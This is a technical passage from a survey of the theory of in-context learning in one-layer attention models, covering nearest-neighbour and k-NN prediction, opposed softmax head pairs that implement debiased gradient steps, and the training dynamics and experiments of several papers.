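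Gradient descent on a linear model is a poor fit for this task. The best multiple of the plain gradient step explains at most d/L of the variance in the answers. For 64 examples in eight dimensions, this limit is one eighth, and it shrinks as the prompt grows.

Li and colleagues start training with every key-query weight at zero except the one that lowers the score of the query's own column. They set that weight to a large negative number, which works like a soft mask.

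From this start, the symmetry of the data keeps nearly all the other weights at zero. Rotating all the inputs together changes neither the distances between them nor the loss, so the d × d block stays a multiple of the identity, ωI. Two numbers then describe the whole matrix, ω and the mask strength ξ. Example i has score ω x_i·x_q, and the query's own column has score ω − ξ.

The loss is still non-convex in these two numbers. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that gradient descent brings it to zero if the starting mask is strong enough and L is at least of order √d·log d. Both ω and ξ − ω grow without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps. (One of the printed conditions on the mask takes the logarithm of a negative number, probably because an exponent lacks a minus sign.)

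Their second theorem covers test data from another distribution. The inputs must still lie on the sphere and the labels must be at most R in size, but inputs and labels can depend on one another in any way. After K training steps, the expected squared difference from nearest-neighbour prediction is at most of order

R²L²·K^(−cδ) + R²·P(near-tie)

for any δ > 0. A near-tie means that some example with a different label is less than δ further from the query than the nearest example, in squared distance. The number c depends on L and d in an unspecified way, so the theorem gives no usable estimate of the training time.

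The rate is a power of K because the total weight on more distant examples shrinks like exp(−ωδ/2) and ω grows only like log K. A corollary states that, for whole-number labels, rounding the prediction gives exactly the nearest label after enough steps. If the theorem's rate is right, the corollary's threshold for K should instead apply to log K, so the number of steps needed could be far larger.

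In simulations, Li and colleagues replaced the special starting weights with random ones and the exact gradient with gradients estimated from batches of 128. They used 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. The heads still learned nearest-neighbour prediction, though more slowly as the numbers of examples and dimensions increased. On test data without near-ties (δ = 0.1), the error fell much faster than the training loss, as the bound suggests.

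### The majority among K neighbours

Copying one label is sensitive to noise, so a common alternative is to take the majority label among the K nearest examples. Wu and Cao (2026) prove in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...* that one softmax head can't do this directly for every prompt if K is odd and between 3 and L − 2. This holds for any finite weights, even if the distances from the query to the examples are all clearly different.

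The case K = 3 contains the main idea. Only the sign of the prediction matters, and dividing by the softmax denominator doesn't change the sign because the denominator is always positive. The head therefore computes a weighted vote, in which each example's weight depends on its own position but not on the positions of the others.

1. Let P be the nearest example, followed by Q and R. If Q and R have the same label and P has the opposite one, Q and R must win. Their combined voting weight must therefore be greater than P's.
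2. Leave these three where they are, and move two other examples closer to the query than P. Now P is the third neighbour, and Q and R should have no influence.
3. If the two new neighbours disagree with each other, P decides the majority. It must win even if Q and R both oppose it, so its voting weight must be greater than theirs combined.

No voting weights can both fall steeply enough with distance for an example to outvote everything further away and stay similar enough across the K nearest neighbours for the majority label to win.

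The proof doesn't extend to several heads. Each head has its own denominator, and moving two examples close to the query increases a sharp head's denominator far more than a wide head's. This can change the relative voting weights of P, Q and R even though none of them has moved. It remains open whether a one-layer model with several heads can compute the majority for every such prompt.

Wu and Cao get around the limit with a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate results into its own input. Each example carries a position code, a vector at right angles to the codes of all the others. The head adds κ times the match between position codes to its usual score. The model then repeats two operations:

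1. It attends to the nearest example not yet selected, and adds that example's label and position code to a running total.
2. It appends the total to the prompt and uses it as the next query. The codes in the total now match those of the selected examples, so a negative κ lowers their scores.

After K − 1 intermediate steps and one final step, the running total contains the sum of the K nearest labels, and its sign gives the majority label. On the unit sphere, inner products lie between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 2ω is enough to push a selected example below all the others. The construction therefore uses a very large ω and κ close to −2ω. For prompts with a fixed minimum gap between distances, large finite weights are enough.

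Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent finds these weights. They fix the output-value matrix, start all key-query weights at zero and train only on the first selection. Then ω grows without limit, κ falls without limit and κ/ω approaches −2. While the penalty is weaker than 2ω, some prompts leave too much weight on the query's own column, which pushes κ down further. Once the penalty exceeds 2ω, the updates to κ become exponentially small while ω keeps growing, which brings the ratio back towards −2. Unlike Li and colleagues, they don't need a mask at the start.

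The full statement requires L to be at least 100√d, which is 317 examples for d = 10, but the experiments used 20 and 40. Training from random weights still produced the predicted pattern, including when the output-value matrix was also trained. The table gives accuracies with 40 examples in ten dimensions.

| Model | K = 3, direct | K = 5, direct | K = 3, with steps | K = 5, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
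| One head, one layer | 74.7% | 68.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Four heads, one layer | 75.1% | 68.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| One head, two layers | 74.7% | 69.2% | 99.1% | 92.8% |

With random labels, always copying the nearest label gives the right majority 75% of the time for K = 3 and 68.75% for K = 5. The direct models have almost exactly the same accuracy, and they predict the nearest label with at least 97.9% accuracy. The three extra heads therefore did not move the model away from nearest-neighbour prediction. This doesn't establish what four heads can represent, because the direct models were trained to reproduce the whole running total, including position codes, rather than just the majority label.

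### More heads on curved targets

Whether a second head should move a model towards gradient descent depends on how much of the target is linear. Affine functions are the clearest case. Two heads with key-query weights γ and −γ and output weights 1/2 + d/(2γ) and 1/2 − d/(2γ) predict the mean label plus a debiased gradient step with η = d, which is the right step size on the unit sphere. For small γ and long prompts, this prediction has no bias, and label noise adds a variance of about (d + 1)σ²/L. The single head that Collins and colleagues analysed has to narrow its window instead, and in five dimensions its error falls only about as fast as 1/√L. Local averaging therefore helps on affine functions only when the model is restricted to one head with μ = 1.

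Extra heads can improve the local average itself on functions with more curvature. He and colleagues describe a multi-head layer as a sum of kernel regressors, and those heads can have different positive key-query weights. For a smooth function, the bias of a narrow head shrinks roughly as 1/ω. Doubling the prediction at 2ω and subtracting the prediction at ω cancels that leading term.

In five dimensions, a head with ω = 10 recovers 81% of the slope of an affine function, a head with ω = 20 recovers 90%, and the combination recovers 99.4%. In long prompts, the combination's noise variance is about nine times that of the ω = 10 head. A single head would need ω ≈ 340 to match the combination's bias, and its noise variance would be about a thousand times that of the ω = 10 head. Both heads give more weight to inputs similar to the query, so this use of subtraction is unrelated to a global gradient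 step. The result is only algebra, though, and does not show that training would find such a pair.

Recent constructions combine kernel regression with gradient descent. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can approximate local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the examples near each query. A window around the query selects the examples, and successive layers fit the polynomial by gradient descent. If the transformer is trained on enough tasks, its error shrinks at the best possible rate for smooth functions.

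This construction also uses opposed heads. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, two attention heads that use ReLU instead of softmax reproduce one linear head exactly, without the small-γ limit that a softmax pair needs. The gradient steps update polynomial coefficients that apply only near the query, so the final prediction is still local. The corresponding result for softmax attention uses a number of layers that grows like (log L)².

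*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) instead uses separate layers for the features and the gradient step. In its theoretical model for piecewise linear functions, a layer of many ReLU heads turns the inputs into nonlinear features that make a curved target linear. A single linear-attention head in the next layer then takes a gradient step on the features' coefficients. Attention-only networks with a nonlinearity could learn nonlinear functions, but stacked linear attention alone could not.

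## How gradient training reaches these weights

On linear targets, two or more softmax heads work best as an opposed pair, but gradient training may not find one. In analyses of much the same layer, He and colleagues find that training leads to an opposed pair, while Chen and colleagues prove that it leads to positive heads only, each working like a single-head model. The starting weights explain most of the difference, because Chen and colleagues begin with weights that can never change sign.

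He and colleagues assume the reduced form, in which head h has only the two numbers ω_h and μ_h, and they replace the true loss with the approximate one. In their experiments, matrices that start random reach the reduced form early in training, but that step is unproven. The approximate loss seems good enough, since with four heads, gradient descent on it followed much the same course as training the full model.

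### How the signs come to match

As before, S_k is the sum of μ_h ω_h^k over the heads and a = (1 + σ²)d/L, which is 0.1375 at d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1. Minus half the gradient of the approximate loss gives the rate at which each weight moves:

```
rate of μ_h = g ω_h − (a/d) [ S₀ + Σ_{k≥2} (d^k/k!) S_k ω_h^k ]
rate of ω_h = g μ_h − (a/d) Σ_{k≥2} (d^k/(k−1)!) S_k μ_h ω_h^(k−1)

g = 1 − (1 + a) S₁
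```

When all the weights are small, g is close to 1 and the other terms hardly matter, so μ_h changes at rate ω_h and ω_h changes at rate μ_h. The sum μ_h + ω_h grows like e^t while the difference μ_h − ω_h shrinks like e^(−t), so the two end up nearly equal and therefore have the same sign. A head that starts at μ = 0.02 and ω = −0.01 has a positive sum, so its ω crosses zero after about half a unit of time and the head becomes positive.

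This growth stops when S₁ reaches 1/(1 + a), where g is zero. In a simulation with two heads, He and colleagues found that (1 + a)S₁ rose quickly to 1 and stayed there.

The S₀ term drives the output weights towards a sum of zero. It lowers every μ_h by the same amount if their sum is positive, and raises them all equally if it is negative. He and colleagues argue that training cannot settle until the sum is zero. This can't hold for a single head, whose best output weight is 1.63 at these settings. Even with several heads, the term's effect is weak. Its rate is aH/d, or 0.055 for two heads, compared with a growth rate of 1 for the weights. A nonzero sum therefore grows early in training, at a rate of about 0.97, and only starts to shrink once g has fallen close to zero.

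### Why the key-query weights become equal in size

With S₁ fixed and S₀ near zero, the part of the loss that can still change is

(a/d) Σ_{k≥2} (d^k/k!) S_k²

Let T be the sum of the |μ_h|. For odd k, the matching signs make every term in S_k positive, so S_k = Σ |μ_h| |ω_h|^k. Now treat |μ_h|/T as the weights in an average over heads. The average of |ω|^k is never less than the k-th power of the average of |ω|, and the average of |ω| is S₁/T. This gives

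S_k ≥ T (S₁/T)^k for odd k

with equality only if every head with a nonzero output weight has the same |ω|. The even terms are squares, so they can't go below zero, and they are exactly zero when the sizes are equal and S₀ = 0. For given S₁ and T, equal sizes therefore give the lowest loss.

This argument locates the minimum but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. It also holds T fixed, whereas T grows during training. As the ω_h shrink towards zero, all the higher sums vanish whether or not the sizes are equal, so equalising them makes less difference.

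Unequal key-query weights among the positive heads add much less to the loss when the weights are small. In one example, a negative head has ω = −0.5, and two positive heads with equal output weights have ω = 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 each. At the usual settings, with S₁ = 0.875, this 20% spread adds about 0.0046 to the loss. The same relative spread around 0.125, which is about where training ends, adds 0.000015. The equalising therefore probably happens mostly while the key-query weights are large.

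### Why |ω| rises and then falls

In the experiments, |ω| overshoots its final value and then comes back down, while the output weights grow throughout. To explain this, He and colleagues study two heads that start at ω = μ = α and ω = μ = −α, with α small. The symmetry of the loss keeps the heads opposed, which leaves one ω and one μ to follow. Writing x for dω², the two weights grow under different conditions:

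- μ grows as long as 2μω (1 + a sinh(x)/x) < 1
- ω grows as long as 2μω (1 + a cosh(x)) < 1

Since cosh(x) is larger than sinh(x)/x, ω stops growing first. Raising either weight brings S₁ closer to its target, but raising ω also concentrates the softmax on fewer examples, which adds variance. After ω peaks, 2μω stays between the two limits, where μ keeps rising and ω keeps falling.

When training starts from α = 0.001 at the usual settings, ω peaks at about 0.57, well above 0.086, the upper limit here for the proof of the approximate loss. He and colleagues estimate that the peak is of order √(log d/d) for large d.

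The final descent runs along a narrow valley in the loss, whose floor is the family of solutions that He and colleagues describe. For each γ > 0, every active head has ω = γ or −γ. The output weights of the positive heads add up to

μ_γ = γ / (2γ² + 2((1 + σ²)/L) sinh(dγ²))

and those of the negative heads add up to −μ_γ. At the trained value γ = 0.1267 the formula gives 3.47, very close to the 3.50 that training found.

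How the heads in each group share μ_γ doesn't affect the prediction, so it depends on the random start. Some heads end up idle, with ω and μ both near zero. The equations suggest that this may happen to heads that grow too late. A head grows at rate g, which is only about 0.0001 by the time the other heads have reached γ = 0.1267, so a head that is still small then hardly grows.

### How fast the weights move along the valley

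He and colleagues estimate the speed of the descent by setting μ to its best value for the current ω and then following ω alone. They conclude that ω falls as 1/(d√t). They call this analysis heuristic, and it greatly overestimates the speed.

Deep in the valley μ is much larger than ω. If the product μω is slightly off, ω corrects it at a rate proportional to μ², and μ at a rate proportional to ω². So ω is the weight that settles first, and μ is the slow one. Working it out in that order, for small dω², gives

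rate of ω ≈ −(2/3) a d² ω⁷

and ω falls only like t^(−1/6). A direct check at ω = 0.3 supports this. With μ near the value where ω is almost settled, the original pair of equations has ω shrinking by about 0.0005 per unit of time. The published formula gives 0.018.

The table compares the two estimates at the usual settings, with time measured from the peak. For scale, the growth from 0.001 to the peak takes somewhat more than six time units.

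| γ | Best μ | Excess error (approximate loss) | Time, ω settling first | Time, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.1712 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 0.1245 | about 100 | 6 |
| 0.13 | 3.38 | 0.1210 | about 15,000 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 0.1209 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7,500 |

These times are for plain gradient flow. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, so the times don't convert to numbers of training steps. They still make it unsurprising that γ stops well short of zero.

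A further reason, according to He and colleagues, is that the final γ depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, because discrete steps bounce between the walls of the valley. These walls get steeper as μ grows. Under the approximate loss, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 becomes unstable once μ passes about 6.6, which corresponds to γ of about 0.066.

### One head for each label

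In the prompts Chen and colleagues study, each label is a vector. After a suitable rotation, entry i of the label depends only on its own block of d_i inputs, and they call each entry a task. The model has at least as many heads as tasks, and training updates the key, query, value and output matrices separately.

Each head has an ω and a μ for every task. The start requires several things:

- the matrices already line up with the blocks, and labels have no influence on the scores;
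- all values of ω and μ are positive and very small, with the same ω for every head;
- for each task, one head leads the others in μ by a clear margin.

Chen and colleagues prove that gradient flow keeps this alignment with the blocks. They don't prove that it would arise from random matrices.

In the warm-up phase, the percentage growth of a head's ω on task i is proportional to its μ on that task. The percentage growth of μ is proportional to ω, minus an interference term from the other heads. While every ω is tiny, this term is nearly the same for all heads, so it doesn't affect which head is ahead. The head with the largest μ has the fastest-growing ω, and the larger ω then makes its μ grow faster. The loss barely changes during this phase.

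Then the loss drops suddenly. In the leading head μ adjusts much faster than ω, so Chen and colleagues set μ to its best value and follow ω:

rate of ω ∝ (1 − d_i ω²) / (2 + r + 1/r), with r = φ_i exp(d_i ω²)/(Lω²)

Here φ_i is 1 plus the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in label i. For small ω, r is very large and ω grows at a rate roughly proportional to ω², so it stays small for a long time and then rises quickly. The wait before this rise is proportional to φ_i/(Lω₀), where ω₀ is the starting value, so halving ω₀ doubles the wait. After nine tenths of the wait, ω is still at most ten times ω₀.

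In the convergence phase, the winning head's ω settles at 1/√d_i, where the factor 1 − d_i ω² is zero, and its output weight μ settles at √d_i/(1 + eφ_i d_i/L). These are the best values for a single head on that task. On the same task, the losing heads' ω stays near its starting size and their μ becomes negligible.

The theorem assumes long prompts, with d/L and every d_i/d bounded away from zero. It holds only for a limited training time, at most exponential in the square root of the key vectors' length, because the approximation errors build up. In a simulation with three heads, three tasks of ten inputs each, and 100 noise-free examples, the weights went through the predicted phases.

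### The factor H

The factor of H between the best single head and one head per task holds only under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues assume as many heads as tasks, and tasks with equal numbers of inputs and equal signal strength. The single head may not use labels in its scores. With x = L/(eφd), the losses relative to always predicting zero are

- best single head: 1/(1 + x)
- one head per task: 1/(1 + Hx)

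up to errors that vanish in long prompts. The ratio is (1 + Hx)/(1 + x), which approaches H only when x is large. In the three-head simulation x is about 1.23, so the predicted ratio is 2.1 instead of 3.

None of this gain comes from subtracting one head from another, and with a single label there is nothing to divide among the heads. The factor H is therefore a different effect from the gain of an opposed pair.

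### Why no opposed pair forms

In the setting of Chen and colleagues, each ω is a product kq of one number from the key matrix and one from the query matrix. Gradient flow changes k at a rate sq and q at a rate sk, so k² − q² stays constant. If k and q start equal, they stay equal, and ω = k² can't be negative. Because k then changes at a rate sk, it can't reach zero in finite time either. The same argument applies to μ, the product of one number from the output matrix and one from the value matrix, which also start equal.

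Every head therefore stays positive, so training from this start cannot produce an opposed pair, which needs a head with negative ω and μ. With unequal starting values, k or q could pass through zero, which would change the sign of ω. A head could also start with q = −k and the same sign flip in its output matrix, and its ω and μ would then start negative and stay negative. The two-head analysis by He and colleagues starts with an opposed pair, so the signs are an assumption there too.

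How much does the restriction cost on a single label? Take the best single head, at ω = 1/√d, and add another head with key-query weight ω₂ and a tiny output weight. The approximate loss changes in proportion to that output weight times

e^u − e·u, where u = √d ω₂

This is never negative, and it is zero only at u = 1, so a small positive output weight can't lower the loss, whatever ω₂ is. The approximate loss is also convex in the output weights, so the same holds for large positive weights and for any number of added heads. If all output weights must be positive, extra heads can't lower the loss, and the end point that Chen and colleagues find for one task is the best available.

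A negative output weight lowers the loss unless u = 1. So if heads can change sign and one head lags behind while another approaches the single-head optimum, training pushes the lagging head's μ negative. If that head's ω₂ is below 1/√d, ω₂ soon turns negative too, and the head becomes the negative half of a pair.

Training need not produce opposed groups of heads. If all the heads start positive and nearly equal, they can arrive at ω = 1/√d together and share the output weight. Any small change leaves their output weights positive, so by the same argument it can't lower the loss, and this is a local minimum. In the approximate flow, then, the initialization can affect the outcome even when signs are free to change. The random initializations that He and colleagues report, however, consistently produced opposed groups.

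### The class in which the optimality proof holds

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of multi-head models and show that their trained model's loss is within a constant factor of it when the number of heads equals the number of tasks. The bound covers only "equiangular" weights. If each head's values of ω, one per task, are written as a vector, then all these vectors must have the same length and every pair must have the same inner product.

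Two opposed heads on one task satisfy this, since their vectors are γ and −γ. For two heads and one task, the bound on the excess error is a/(1 + a), and the opposed pair's excess error approaches it as γ shrinks. Positive heads reach only ea/(1 + ea). In this case the best model lies inside the class, but training from a positive start does not reach it.

With three or more heads on one task, the class excludes solutions that split the heads into positive and negative groups. At least two of the heads must share a sign, so their product is γ², while the product of a positive and a negative head is −γ². The class also excludes an opposed pair with an idle third head, because the idle head's vector has length zero. The optimality result therefore can't be used to argue against the four-head solutions of He and colleagues.

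When there are as many heads as tasks, sharing heads across tasks can give a lower loss than assigning one head to each task. With two tasks and two heads, an opposed pair can predict both labels by comparing all d inputs. In long prompts, the pair's loss is about φd/L, while one head per task gives about (e/2)φd/L, which is 1.36 times as large. With three tasks and three heads, one head per task has the lower loss, about (e/3)φd/L. When He and colleagues trained two heads on two labels, they found a shared pair, though their labels had some inputs in common.

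### How linear attention divides the work

In softmax attention, the sign of a head matters because of the mean-label term. Linear attention has no such term, so negating both weights of a linear head leaves its prediction unchanged. Linear heads can still divide the work in another way, and *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025) shows that this depends on how the model stores its key-query weights.

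They use noise-free labels and Gaussian inputs with covariance Λ. With w = (1/L) Σ y_i x_i, the coefficients after one gradient step of size 1, a layer of linear heads predicts

ŷ = Σ_h μ_h wᵀA_h x_q

If each A_h is a single trained matrix, the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network, and its output depends only on the sum Σ μ_h A_h. The loss then has two kinds of stationary point, an unstable one at zero and the global minimum. From a small start, the loss stays flat and then drops once. For Λ equal to the identity, Zhang and colleagues solve for the full course of training in the limit of a very small start. Throughout training, the layer takes a gradient step, and the step size rises along an S-shaped curve from zero to 1/(1 + (d + 1)/L). Extra heads do not change this final value.

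Real transformers train keys and queries separately and usually give each head low rank. If each head has rank one, A_h is k_h q_hᵀ, and the layer needs at least d heads to represent every solution. Training now has 2^d stationary solutions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. From a small start, it passes close to d + 1 of them in order. At each drop in the loss, one head's key and query align with the eigenvector that has the largest remaining eigenvalue. After m drops, the layer performs principal component regression, using only the m directions in which the inputs vary most.

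For a run with four heads, 31 examples and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, then a final loss of 0.14. The simulated curves matched these values well. The time to learn a direction scales as one over its squared eigenvalue, so the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as the one with eigenvalue 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues prove which solutions are stationary. Their account of the order in which training visits them relies on simulations and on an assumed form for the weights, in which a growing head has key, query and output weights of equal size. This assumption reduces each drop in the loss to an equation for a single number v, which at first grows at rate λ²v², where λ is the eigenvalue. The wait before a drop is therefore inversely proportional to the starting value of v, as in the softmax analysis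 of Chen and colleagues, so starting ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer. If each head has a single trained matrix instead of separate keys and queries, the wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting value, and starting ten times smaller adds a fixed delay.

Between these extremes, rank determines how many plateaus are visible. All the key-query pairs in a head share one output weight, and once that weight has grown, the rest of the head learns quickly. With eight input dimensions, rank-one heads gave eight plateaus, rank-two heads gave four clear ones, and rank-four heads gave two. A full-rank head, like those of He and colleagues, can learn every direction at once.

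When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax, the loss again fell in one drop with a single matrix per head and in several drops with separate rank-one keys and queries. The plateaus were less flat than in linear attention. In the linear models, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest ones the loss fell smoothly from the first step.

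## Experiments that vary the number of heads

Most of the theory so far assumes that each head already has the reduced form, or starts training from weights chosen to preserve that form. He et al. ran experiments without either assumption. They varied the number of heads and trained every entry of the key, query, value and output matrices from the default random start of the software library PyTorch. The main runs used the settings given at the start (d = 5, L = 40, σ² = 0.1) and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Each took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

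With one head, the model learned a wide, rescaled average of the labels. With two, three or four heads, it learned the same approximate gradient step.

### The learned matrices

As before, the key-query weight ω and the output weight μ describe each trained head. The table compares their learned values with the values at the minimum of the approximate loss. S₁ is the sum of μω over the heads, which is the step size for an opposed pair.

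| Model | Learned ω | Learned μ | Learned S₁ | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.74 | ω = 0.447, μ = 1.63, S₁ = 0.73 |
| Two heads | ±0.127 | ±3.50 | 0.887 | ω towards 0, S₁ = 0.879 |
| Four heads | about ±0.13, one head idle | about 3.5 and −3.5, summed over each group | about 0.89 | same as two heads |

For one head, ω is 16% above its theoretical value and μ is 13% below its own, but their product is off by less than 2%. The approximate formula probably overstates how much a large ω raises the loss. It treats the softmax denominator as fixed, but in a prompt of 40 examples, a few very large kernel values also raise the denominator, which keeps the weights more even than the formula assumes. The more exact long-prompt formula from Cui and colleagues puts the best ω for noise-free labels at 0.35, which is further from 0.52.

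The two-head prediction is much better because the theoretical step size, 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/L), is exactly the best one for the debiased gradient predictor at any prompt length, even though it comes from an approximate loss. The learned step is 0.9% larger, which adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error.

He et al. also stress that γ settles at about 0.13 for two, three and four heads. These runs shared the training settings that affect where γ stops, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The step size is the better test because the theory predicts its value.

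In the four-head model, one head was positive and two were negative, with the negative heads' output weights summing to about −3.5. The fourth head was idle: its key-query matrix looked disordered early in training, then shrank to zero along with its output weights. Three-head models also had idle heads with some random seeds, so the number of working heads depends partly on the seed. The model computes the same function whether or not some heads are idle. He and colleagues credit Cui and colleagues with observing earlier that two-head models have heads of opposite sign and that models with more than two heads perform equally well.

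### Error curves and prompt length

He et al. then tested the trained models on prompts with 10 to 100 examples. The curves for two, three and four heads coincided with one another and with those for the plain and debiased gradient steps, and lay below the curve for one head. Ridge regression did better than all of them.

The formulas for the two kinds of step reproduce the result mentioned earlier, that softmax models keep improving past 40 examples while linear attention gets worse. If a model applies a debiased step of fixed size η to a prompt of L examples, its excess error is

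1 − 2η(L − 1)/L + η²(L − 1)(L + d(1 + σ²))/L²

Linear attention multiplies the sum Σ y_i x_i·x_q by a number fixed in training. The best multiplier at 40 examples is 1/46.5, and it stays the same at every other length. The table gives calculated excess errors, with η = 0.887 for the softmax pair. The error of least squares is an upper limit on the error of ridge regression.

| Examples in the test prompt | Softmax pair | Linear, multiplier fixed at 40 examples | Linear, divided by the actual count | Least squares |
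|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.015 |
| 60 | 0.100 | 0.26 | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 1.62 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

At 100 examples, the fixed multiplier gives linear attention a step size of about 2.15. Its predictions are then on average more than twice the right answer, and its error is larger than that of a model that always predicts zero. The error is lowest at about 43 examples, which is consistent with the rise in error that He and colleagues found beyond 40. With the pair of softmax heads, more examples reduce the noise without changing the step size.

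The fourth column shows a linear layer that divides by the number of examples in the prompt. It does about as well as the softmax pair at every length. He and colleagues present the length test as an advantage of softmax attention, which is true when the comparison is with layers that use a fixed multiplier. The advantage comes from dividing by a sum over the prompt, and a designer could add a similar division to linear attention by counting the examples.

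Softmax models don't adapt completely either. The best debiased step is 0.65 at 10 examples and 0.95 at 100, but the trained pair uses 0.887 at every length. In very long prompts, its excess error levels off at (1 − 0.887)², or 0.013. The single head's levels off at about 0.068 because its S₁ is only 0.74. By these formulas, the pair is slightly more accurate with 100 examples than the trained single head would be with an unlimited number.

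### Why the weights are better evidence than the curves

The plain and debiased gradient steps have nearly identical error curves, so the curves alone could not have shown which one the two-head model learned. Adding 1 to every label shifts the plain prediction by ηx̄·x_q, typically about 0.31 in these prompts, but leaves the debiased prediction unchanged. The output weights of the two trained heads sum to almost zero, so the model must behave like the debiased version.

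The same problem can arise when comparing one head with two. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* gives the extreme case, in which a single softmax head with unlimited context matches a gradient step up to a scale factor. On long Gaussian prompts, one head with μ = 1/ω and an opposed pair with step size 1 would both have almost no excess error. The single head would still compute an average of the labels with positive weights, and the two models could give quite different answers on inputs from another distribution.

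Examining the learned weights settles such questions because the weights determine the prediction for every prompt, including prompts unlike the training data. For example, the output weights of the trained pair of heads cap its predictions at 3.5 times the range of the labels. In tests on ordinary prompts, predictions would rarely come near this limit.

This evidence depends on how well the reduced form describes the matrices. He and colleagues show the fit with heat maps, in which the unwanted entries are close to zero but not exactly zero. Since the model has one layer and no other components, these entries can have little effect on ordinary prompts, and the close match with the predicted step size supports that. He and colleagues also say that the choice of optimiser, batch size, learning rate and data settings made little difference.

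A formula can still have more than one fair description. For example, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) compares linear, kernel and softmax versions of a one-head layer on classification, and argues that such a layer may classify by kernel gradient descent. This account is close to the functional view of one head described earlier.

### Other functions in place of the exponential

When He et al. replaced the exponential with other functions f, two-head models still learned opposed pairs. The table gives the weights of each model. The last column gives the step size after the earlier correction, for a query of typical length.

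| f(u) | Size of ω | Size of μ | Step size from slope at zero | Step size for a typical query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(u) | 0.127 | 3.50 | 0.887 | 0.89 |
| 1 + tanh(u) | 0.150 | 3.34 | 1.004 | 0.91 |
| 1 + 0.5u | 0.368 | 2.40 | 0.881 | 0.88 |
| 1 + 0.8u | 0.241 | 2.28 | 0.880 | 0.88 |
| 1 + u | 0.198 | 2.22 | 0.879 | 0.88 |
| (1 + 0.5u)² | 0.288 | 1.76 | 1.012 | 0.92 |
| (1 + 0.8u)² | 0.181 | 1.75 | 1.013 | 0.92 |
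| (1 + u)² | 0.145 | 1.74 | 1.013 | 0.92 |

The eight functions amount to only four. In 1 + Cu and (1 + Cu)², the constant C always multiplies ω, so a model with a smaller C can make exactly the same predictions with a larger ω. The squared models confirm this, with Cω values of 0.144, 0.145 and 0.145 and almost equal output weights. Changing C therefore tests whether training still works after a change of units, which it does, but doesn't add a new kind of attention.

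The four functions are still a useful test because they treat large scores differently, with tanh levelling off. But the models' error curves all follow the gradient steps closely, apart from small deviations for the squared functions on short prompts. These models also improve with longer prompts, as expected if the division by a sum is what matters.

The path to the pair varied more. With tanh, the size of ω rose and then fell, as it does with the exponential. The paths were more complicated with the straight line and the square, and He and colleagues do not explain why.

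### Correlated inputs

A head can easily learn a multiple of the identity when its inputs are independent and have equal variance. To test correlated inputs, He and colleagues gave input coordinates j and k a correlation of 0.5^|j−k|. They kept d = 5 and L = 40 and trained two heads.

The heads again ended up with opposite signs. Their output weights were about the usual size, and their key-query blocks were the ±γΩ described earlier, where Ω acts as a preconditioner.

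The obvious candidate for Ω is the inverse of the covariance matrix Λ. For this pattern of correlations, the inverse has a convenient property: only entries on the diagonal and directly beside it are nonzero. The learned blocks had small but visible entries two places from the diagonal as well. He and colleagues therefore proposed a different matrix, the inverse of

(1 + 1/L) Λ + ((tr Λ + dσ²)/L) I

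where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. This inverse is the best preconditioner for a plain gradient step on prompts of length L. The added multiple of the identity makes up for the sampling error in 40 examples, much as the penalty does in ridge regression. Working out both candidates for the experiment gives these entries:

| Matrix | Diagonal | One place off | Two places off |
|---|---|---|---|
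| Inverse covariance | 1.33 at the corners, 1.67 elsewhere | −0.67 | 0 |
| Best preconditioner at L = 40 | 1.07 at the corners, 1.26 elsewhere | −0.44 to −0.46 | −0.03 |

Training fixes Ω only up to a scale, since γ can absorb any common factor, so only the relative sizes of Ω's entries can distinguish the two candidates. The small entries two places off the diagonal are the most informative. They are exactly zero under the first candidate and about 3% of the size of the diagonal under the second. The heat maps fit the second candidate better.

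He et al. call this a conjecture, and the exact answer for a softmax pair is probably slightly different again. For the debiased step, the same calculation gives the formula above with 1 in place of 1 + 1/L. This changes the entries by about 2%, too little to see in a heat map.

### Two labels with shared inputs

In the last group of experiments, each example has six inputs and two labels. The first label depends on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6, with the same coefficients for inputs 3 and 4 in both. Label noise and prompt length are the same as before. He and colleagues trained models with one to four heads, and each number of heads produced a different arrangement.

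With one head, the model computed a single set of softmax weights and used it for both labels. Each input had its own key-query weight, about 0.5 for the shared inputs 3 and 4 and about 0.42 for the others.

**Two heads.** The model learned one opposed pair and again used it for both labels, with key-query weights of about 0.13 for the shared inputs and 0.12 for the others. The second weight is smaller because an input that matters for only one label adds noise to the prediction of the other, so the pair should take a smaller step along it. A rough calculation gives best steps of 0.90 for shared inputs and 0.81 for the rest. Their ratio is 0.91, which matches 0.12/0.13 as closely as two-digit weights allow.

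With four heads, each label got its own pair. The heads in a pair had key-query weights of zero for the two inputs that their label does not depend on, and output weights of zero for the other label. By the same rough calculation, this lowers the excess error per label from about 0.10 to 0.07.

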